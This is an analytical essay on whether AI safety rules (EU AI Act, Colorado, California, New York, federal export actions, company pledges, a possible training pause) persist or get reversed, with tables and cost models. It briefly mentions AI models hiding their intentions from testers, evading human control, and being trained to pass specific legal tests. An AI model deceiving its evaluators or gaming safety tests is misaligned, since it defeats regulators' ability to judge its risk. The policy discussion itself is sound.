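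Two state laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models remain. California's, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, and legislators dropped the most expensive requirements before passing this one, so its survival is weaker evidence of durability than it looks.

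New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Federal control without a licensing law

While the administration was attacking state rules, it was also taking more control of the most capable models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

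On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

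If so, this licensing system would be particularly easy to end, because the administration set it up without a vote in Congress and a later president could abandon it the same way. It would still be unusually hard to show that the system was inefficient. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November. Without published criteria, outsiders can't estimate how many releases the government has delayed or whether the delays prevented any harm, and companies may not even know when the policy has ended.

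On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Trump revoked Biden's order for burdening AI companies, but he has now obtained some similar promises from them, though no statute requires the companies to keep them.

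### Promises that companies made to themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, was probably the strictest company commitment. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. The Center for AI Safety cited this decision in a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

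OpenAI had made a smaller change in April 2025, when it announced that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A company can drop such a promise without anyone else's consent, so veto points don't protect the promise. The company is also most likely to drop it when keeping it would be expensive. Anthropic's pledge was formally in force for more than two years but never led to a pause. As competition grew, keeping the pledge could have cost Anthropic much more than it had in 2023.

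### Were rules weakened before anyone had to comply?

Europe's high-risk duties and the Colorado law suggest that governments soften AI rules before they apply and leave them alone afterwards. The table adds the other cases, including a Utah law that makes some businesses disclose their use of AI.

| Rule | Legal form | Adopted | Duties began | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI | Executive order | October 2023 | Early 2024, in part | Revoked January 2025 |
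| Utah disclosure law | State statute | March 2024 | May 2024 | Narrowed May 2025 |
| Colorado's first AI law | State statute | May 2024 | Never | Delayed August 2025, replaced May 2026 |
| EU banned practices | EU regulation | June 2024 | February 2025 | Kept, with one addition |
| EU staff training | EU regulation | June 2024 | February 2025 | Loosened July 2026 |
| EU general-purpose models | EU regulation | June 2024 | August 2025 | Kept |
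| EU transparency | EU regulation | June 2024 | August 2026 | Kept, with a short grace period for marking |
| EU high-risk systems | EU regulation | June 2024 | Not yet | Postponed July 2026 |
| US limits on chip exports | Agency regulation | January 2025 | Never, for the most part | Dropped May 2025 |
| California frontier law | State statute | September 2025 | January 2026 | Kept |
| New York frontier law | State statute | December 2025 | Due January 2027 | Weakened early 2026 |
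| Anthropic's pause pledge | Company policy | September 2023 | At once, but never triggered | Removed February 2026 |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Export-control action | June 2026 | At once | Lifted July 2026 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | September 2026 | First deadline December 31, 2026 | Too early to say |

The first 11 rows are the binding rules with general duties. Governments weakened or ended seven of them, four before the duties began and three after. This only slightly supports the pattern.

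A fairer test also has to account for how long the rules spent in each period. Every rule with a delayed start spends its first months or years not yet applying, so some early changes would fall in that period by chance. Up to the first major change or early December 2026 (counting Colorado's law until its replacement), these 11 rules spent a combined ten years or so waiting to apply and about eight years in application. The four changes before application work out to 0.4 a year, and the three after it to just under 0.4. On these figures, a rule was about as likely to undergo a major change in a given year after it started to apply as before.

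The pattern looks stronger when we consider how much each change was worth to companies. The European high-risk duties and Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination were among the most demanding rules in the table, and governments changed both before anyone had to comply. The three rules that governments weakened after companies had to comply were cheaper to follow. They required companies to report on very large models, train their staff or tell customers about AI. No government in the table has yet relaxed an expensive duty that companies were already carrying out.

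That could mean costly rules become harder to reverse once they take effect, as models based on investment would predict. But legislators tend to give the most expensive duties the longest lead times, so those duties are the most likely not to have taken effect when opponents organize. A start date may also draw attention to a rule, as an expiry date does under a sunset clause. European legislators separated the AI changes from the rest of the Omnibus so that they could finish before August 2, and Colorado legislators had less than two weeks to pass their replacement before the session ended.

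The duties on general-purpose models survived, but that doesn't settle the matter. They were already in force, but they also didn't have the problem officials cited for postponing the high-risk rules, because companies had a code of practice to follow. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code. Meta had refused. Most of the large developers had already committed, so there was less pressure to reopen this part of the Act.

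### Why three years of data are not enough

If governments kept weakening AI rules at a rate of 0.4 times per rule per year, fewer than 2 percent of the rules would go ten years without a major change. That rate is unlikely to continue, because the most vulnerable rules tend to be weakened first. Freitas-Groff could follow some policies for a century, but none of these AI rules is much more than three years old.

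The table's 14 rows are also not fully independent. Five are parts of one European law, which legislators amended once. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 order, dropped the chip rule and joined the lawsuit against Colorado, so a different result in the 2024 election might have changed all three outcomes. The choice of cases matters too, since the table leaves out Asian rules, including South Korea's broad AI law, which took effect in January 2026 with a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

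Measuring persistence in the strict sense also requires comparing places that adopted a rule with places that nearly did. California's 2024 veto of an AI safety bill is not a clean comparison, because the state passed a milder law a year later. Researchers would need many near misses, and decades to see which places reversed their decisions.

Most importantly, these rules are too new to have defenders like the prison guards and licence owners who protect older policies. The European duties that would require companies to hire independent assessors for high-risk AI have not started yet. Six American companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, and those auditors may become one of the first groups whose income depends on AI safety rules.

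## Whether an installed AI safety regime could be reversed

No AI safety rule has yet been both expensive and in force for long, so no government has had the chance to try removing one. The debate is therefore about hypothetical regimes. Much of it concerns a pause, meaning a ban on training models more capable than today's, because a mistaken pause would probably cost more than any other mistaken AI rule.

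### How a pause could become indefinite

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of an indefinite pause on advanced AI. He meant legal restrictions that last more than ten years and have no fixed end date, though they need not be permanent. Governments might ban advanced AI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They might adopt a short pause and keep extending it, as Barnett thinks Germany did with its 2011 nuclear moratorium. Or they might leave AI development legal but make the rules so strict that hardly anyone can comply, which he compares to American nuclear licensing.

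Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody could show that the danger had passed. People worry most about AI that hides its intentions from its testers. If companies had to prove that a new model wasn't doing this, he doubts they could do so within decades, let alone six months.

Ending a pause could also become more dangerous the longer it lasts. Chips and training methods would keep improving, and companies could use all the improvements at once when the pause ended. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, cites a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, companies could get eight times as much out of the same chips after a two-year pause, and 64 times as much after four years. A government that feared the jump might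 extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump bigger. This is path dependence in Pierson's sense, because each extension makes it riskier to stop. The effect would be weaker if research slowed during the pause, which is likely if nobody could test ideas on large models.

Barnett's historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. Germany had already decided on a phase-out, and its moratorium ended an attempt to postpone that phase-out. His own list also includes moratoriums that ended quickly, such as scientists' 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. A short list of chosen cases can't show how often temporary bans become permanent. Most people may also still want the bans that lasted, such as those on cloning humans and on testing nuclear weapons above ground, in which case these bans have survived without being locked in.

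### A long halt without a police state

Barnett thinks keeping a pause for more than a few decades would take something like a world government, because any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, and cheaper computing would let more and more people train advanced models. He therefore opposes an indefinite pause, though he is open to licences and compulsory insurance for AI companies.

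Other people accept that a long halt is possible but expect it to be much less dramatic. Someone told in 1978 that American companies would start hardly any new reactors for the next 45 years might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. In fact, one industry stagnated while the rest of the economy kept growing. Opposition from scientists and activists has similarly held back research on cooling the planet artificially, mostly without any law against it. On this view, a halt is easier to sustain than it looks, because innovation happens in a few places and doesn't easily move when regulation stifles it, and because countries that flout international rules seldom attract the best researchers.

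Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate that included Barnett, adds that California has more or less banned building houses, which people a century ago might have thought would require a police state. Barnett replied that people at the time did foresee strict zoning, and that an AI ban, unlike a housing ban, can't tolerate exceptions, because a model trained in Switzerland would defeat a ban in the United States.

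If the muddling-along view is right, a mistaken pause would be harder to end than the one Barnett describes, because an office that turns down licence applications would have few enemies compared with the millions a world police state would have. A pause would also leave today's models in use, so the public would lose only products it had never seen. But the historical examples cover about 50 years at most, and few of the halted technologies had a large industry behind them, whereas AI already has one.

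David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the same debate, said afterwards that Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He still didn't believe that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. He is probably right, but one holdout with a veto would be enough to keep the policy in place.

### How supporters of restraint reply

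Some supporters of a pause don't mind if it lasts. Holly Elmore, who organizes protests against AI companies, told Alexander that most campaigners want a long pause. Researchers might use it to learn how to make AI safe, and if they never did, people would at least still be alive. Alexander notes that overcautious regulators usually prevent bad things along with good ones. He thinks people who fear that AI could destroy the world should perhaps accept that tradeoff.

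A more common reply is that a pause is more likely to be too short. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that some safety problems could take years or decades to solve, and that racing would make it very hard to stop for long enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a country that pauses while it is ahead of its rivals. The pause has to start before the risk gets too high, last long enough for researchers to reduce it, and end before the rivals catch up. In one scenario, researchers need 35.5 months, but the country's lead allows a pause of only 12.

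Carlsmith takes Barnett's worry more seriously. He wants governments to build both the ability to stop AI development and a procedure for approving the next step, which he calls "green-lighting". He criticizes campaigners who would keep a pause until there is a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement. During a delay, people keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and humanity remains exposed to dangers such as engineered pandemics. He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get.

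That range can serve as a rule for when to end a pause. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and halves with every year of research. The fifth year would lower it by only about 0.6 points, so if a year of pause must lower the risk by at least 1 point, the pause should end after four years, with the risk at 1.25 percent. If the threshold is 0.1 points, it should end after seven years, with the risk at about 0.16 percent. Neither threshold requires proof that AI is safe, but people would have to agree on numbers that nobody can measure well.

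Approving AI training is harder between rival countries than within one. An American company can show its safety evidence to an American regulator without much fear that the details will reach competitors. An international body would probably employ both Chinese and American staff, and the evidence might show them how each country's best models work. Countries may therefore find it easier to agree on a treaty that only forbids training than on one that also includes a way to approve it. Such a treaty would have no procedure for ending the pause gradually.

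### When the industry grows faster than the rules

Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that the greater danger is that weak rules become permanent. Policymakers don't yet know what the right rules are, and they learn mostly by watching people use AI. Meanwhile the industry grows and gains political power, so policymakers may be unable to adopt the right rules by the time they know what they are. He points to cryptocurrency companies, which used their market value to fund the largest political contributions of the 2024 American elections.

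The early leaders could also lock in their own technology. If a newcomer has a better approach, established companies can lobby for standards that favor theirs. Newcomers who expect this will imitate the leaders, and nobody will explore the alternatives.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives another reason to act early. When harm spreads through connected systems, each delay can multiply it, while the drawbacks of acting too soon usually accumulate without multiplying. For example, closing a border in the first week of a pandemic does much more good than closing it in the tenth, even though officials know less in the first week.

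Callander's main remedy is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry gets strong. Opponents in Congress would then have to pass a law to take that authority away, which usually requires 60 votes in the Senate. He also suggests keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy, so that no single group of companies has all it needs to win.

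The agency would protect a mistaken rule as well as a good one. Callander also makes the decline in governments' power sound steadier than it has been in other industries. Airlines and trucking companies had decades to build political influence and still lost their protection, partly because independent agencies turned against them. But those companies were defending rules that benefited them. An industry that wants to prevent rules has an easier job because it needs to control only one veto point.

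### Who would fight over an AI regime

A licensing system would be harder to remove once people had invested in it. Testing companies, auditors and compliance staff would earn their living from it, and a large developer might defend it too. If the rules cost the developer $100 million a year but keep out a rival that would take $300 million a year of its profits, the developer is $200 million a year better off with them. A smaller company with no such profits to protect would want the rules repealed.

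Early in a pause, AI companies would have a reason to seek its reversal, because they have already invested in data centers and researchers that they want to use. That could change if the pause lasted. In Coate and Morris's model, suspending a policy can end it for good if firms move elsewhere in the meantime. Similarly, AI companies might rent out their data centers for other work and lose their best researchers to other fields. After ten years, few people might still gain much from ending the pause.

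The wealth of the regime's opponents is a strong reason to expect reversal. If a licensing law brought testing companies $200 million a year in profit and cost developers $10 billion a year, the testers would pay at most $200 million a year to keep it, while the developers could profitably spend up to 50 times as much to end it. In American imprisonment, by contrast, the people with the most to gain from reform have little money, and many of them can't vote. Coate and Morris assume that only a policy's beneficiaries lobby, so their result wouldn't apply here unless the developers were divided.

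Public attention makes change more likely, in either direction. Freitas-Groff found that policies with more news coverage persisted less, and AI gets a lot of coverage. For example, *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño 2026) responds to a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a pause. While senators and think tanks are arguing about AI in public, a costly rule is unlikely to survive just because people have forgotten it, though it might after twenty years of little attention.

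Attention can also make officials afraid to relax a rule. If a legislator votes to end AI licensing and an AI system then causes a disaster, people will remember the vote. But if the legislator keeps a useless rule, the public will never see the medicine or cheaper services it prevented. Governors face a similar problem when they release prisoners. Fear of blame would matter most just after an AI accident, and it may be the main reason to think a strict AI rule could outlast good evidence against it.

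### Orders, statutes and treaties

How easily a government could end an AI regime, or loosen it, would depend a great deal on its legal form.

| Form | Who can end it | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | The president |
| Statute | The House, the Senate and usually the president | The same, or an agency if the law lets it |
| Treaty | Often any member, for itself | Usually all the members together |

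An order therefore points towards reversal, and a statute points the other way.

A treaty can be harder to adjust than to leave. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later without a vote in Congress. Rewriting the treaty would have required Russia's agreement. Treaties that nobody leaves can last a long time, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions one that stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Any law Congress had passed to carry out an AI treaty would stay in force after the United States left the treaty, until Congress repealed it.

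Rivalry between countries makes it harder for one country to keep a costly rule alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leading country could pause alone for about 12 months before its rival overtook it. This figure mostly reflects the model's assumption that the rival needs 12 months to catch up. But even three years would be far shorter than the decades Barnett worries about. Pressure to end the pause would grow as the rival caught up.

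Most supporters ask for a mutual pause instead, and *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who keep answering as if supporters wanted a unilateral one. Carlsmith shows why a mutual pause could be stable with an example in which the risk of extinction is 10 percent if both countries hold back and 50 percent if one rushes ahead alone. A country that believed these numbers wouldn't want to rush even if it could get away with it, since winning the race isn't worth an extra 40 percent chance that everyone dies. So each country holds back as long as it expects the other to.

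The same reasoning implies that the pause would end if the danger turned out to be small. Suppose new research showed that the risk was 2 percent if one country rushed and 1 percent if both held back. Either country might accept the extra percentage point to win, and once one started, the other would have little reason to wait. A treaty between two rivals may last only until one of them stops believing in it, whereas a statute can last as long as one supporter with a veto still backs it. The treaty's fragility protects against a pause that goes on too long, but it also means that one overconfident government could end a pause that everyone still needed.

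Distrust could prevent a treaty. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that Washington would accept a freeze without a way to check Beijing's compliance, or that Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead. Inspectors can find large data centers, but secret research on better training methods is much harder to detect. At the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. He concludes that a pause of a few years is feasible but one lasting decades may not be.

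A pause could therefore remain law after it had stopped working. Careful companies would still obey it and pay for it while others trained powerful models in secret.

### What a quiet year shows

Suppose a country has had an AI safety regime for ten years without a disaster. If the regime prevents every disaster, those ten years are no evidence about whether it was needed. Someone who thought at the start that there was a 50 percent chance the danger was real should still think so.

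Near misses can provide better evidence. Suppose that if the danger is real, inspectors have a 10 percent chance each year of catching a model doing something that could have led to a disaster, and that if it isn't, they have no chance. The chance of ten years without a near miss is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, if the danger is real, and 100 percent if it isn't. After ten such years, someone who initially put the chance that the danger is real at 50 percent should lower it to 26 percent (0.35 divided by 1.35).

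A rule that lets companies build and test models under supervision can produce evidence about whether it is still needed. A total ban produces much less, because nobody builds the models that would show whether the danger is real. This is a reason to expect a ban to last longer than a licensing system, even if both are equally unnecessary. Near misses are still ambiguous evidence, since companies have a motive to dismiss them and auditors have a motive to exaggerate them.

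### What a mistake would cost

Suppose an AI regime costs society 1 unit a year. It has a 30 percent chance of preventing an expected loss of 5 units a year, so its benefit is 1.5 units a year and its net benefit is 0.5. Researchers then discover the danger is smaller than they thought, and the chance falls to 10 percent. The benefit drops to 0.5, and the regime now has a net cost of 0.5 a year.

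The total loss from an AI safety regime that loses 0.5 units a year depends on how soon the government repeals it. If the chance of repeal is 2 percent a year, the regime lasts another 50 years on average and the expected loss is 25 units (0.5 ÷ 0.02). Raising that chance to 20 percent shortens the average to five years and reduces the expected loss by 22.5 units, to 2.5.

But if the evidence had not changed, the regime would still be worth 0.5 a year. It would provide a further 25 units of benefit at a hazard of 2 percent but only 2.5 at 20 percent, so making repeal easier would lose the same 22.5 units. The table compares four kinds of regime, assuming that each is equally likely to remain worthwhile or to turn out to be a mistake.

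| Repeal hazard | If still worthwhile | If a mistake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in both cases | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| 20% in both cases | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2% if worthwhile, 20% if a mistake | +25 | −2.5 | +11.25 |
| 20% if worthwhile, 2% if a mistake | +2.5 | −25 | −11.25 |

Changing the hazard of repeal equally for mistaken and good rules makes no difference to the average here. Making a mistaken rule easier to repeal than a good one does help, but politics could easily make the good rule easier to repeal. Companies will fight an AI rule hardest when it stops them from training something powerful, which may be when the rule matters most. A rule that no longer restrains anyone important may attract little opposition, even if thousands of small companies still have to fill in the forms.

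The example treats a repeal as permanent, but a government could adopt the rule again if the danger returned, unless a catastrophe came first. It also doesn't discount future years, and discounting would shrink the long-lasting losses and benefits. Finally, it assumes that the good regime is worth as much per year as the bad one wastes. If the chance of preventing the loss were 60 percent instead of 30, the regime would be worth 2 a year, and a low hazard of repeal would be better on average unless the chance of a mistake was above 80 percent. People who think AI could kill everyone believe the benefits are much larger still, so they can reasonably care less about how easily a government could repeal the rules.

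### Writing rules that a government can undo

Legislators can make a regime easier to correct by including expiry dates, scheduled reviews, thresholds that an agency can change, or conditions for repeal set in advance. The European Union's AI Act uses scheduled reviews and adjustable thresholds for some of its most important rules.

An expiry date helps only if renewal votes depend on the evidence. It suits a pause better than a duty to test models, because a pause costs more each year and people would learn more quickly whether it was useful. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as one way to keep the institutions behind a pause from becoming entrenched. But if companies knew when a pause would end, they would stockpile chips and start their largest training runs as soon as it did. A law could avoid this by ending the pause over several years, raising the permitted size of training runs in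 steps.

Scheduled reviews make it more likely that someone will at least look at an old rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must check every year whether to change the EU AI Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must also conduct a wider review by August 2028 and every four years after that, and evaluate the whole Act by August 2029.

The European Commission produced its first yearly report in 2026, so the reviews do happen, but nobody is obliged to act on the findings. The wording of the 2028 review also leans towards more regulation. Under the European Union's text, the Commission must consider extending the broad areas on the high-risk list or adding new ones, with no mention of removing any. The wording for the yearly check of individual uses within those areas is more neutral.

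The Act also lets the Commission change some rules without a new law. It can add or remove high-risk uses, and it can change the computing threshold, now 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The Commission could raise the threshold if cheaper computing led to harmless models exceeding it. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block either kind of change.

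However, it wouldn't let the Commission abolish the high-risk duties. The Commission may take a use off the list only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. Even postponing the duties took a new law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which needed about eight months from proposal to adoption. If the whole approach turned out to be mistaken, Europe would have to go through the same slower process of passing a new law.

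According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission's powers to adjust the AI Act's rules last five years and then continue automatically, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the powers at any time. Revocation would leave the rules in force and make them harder to change, because the Commission could no longer adjust them. People who want a lighter Act could therefore make it harder to achieve by attacking the Commission's discretion.

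Discretion also has risks, because an agency that can loosen a rule can usually tighten it too. An agency has some reason to keep finding a danger if its budget depends on that danger, and some reason to overlook it if its officials hope to work for AI companies. The American trucking commission used its discretion to let new companies into the industry, but only after decades of keeping them out.

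Conditions for repeal would most directly address Barnett's problem of a pause that nobody knows how to end. A law might end licensing if, for three years, independent testers with full access to the largest models can't get any of them to help with a serious attack or evade human control. Kolt and colleagues found nothing this specific in the AI Act or in three other prominent frameworks from the United States and China. They think vagueness has advantages, because legislators can't anticipate every contingency. Companies might also train models to pass the particular tests in the law, which would meet the condition without removing the danger.

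Such conditions could also make better rules possible. In Austen-Smith and colleagues' example, the two parties adopt factory rules, though both would do better with a pollution tax that ended automatically when the downturn came. Similarly, an AI company might accept a strict testing law more readily if it trusted that the law would end once the danger had passed.

In a safer version, the condition would trigger a vote instead of ending the law automatically. If the testers found nothing for three years, both chambers would have to vote on repeal within 90 days. Legislators could keep the law if they thought the companies had gamed the tests. A committee chair could no longer block repeal by never scheduling a vote, although a president who still believed in the danger could veto it.
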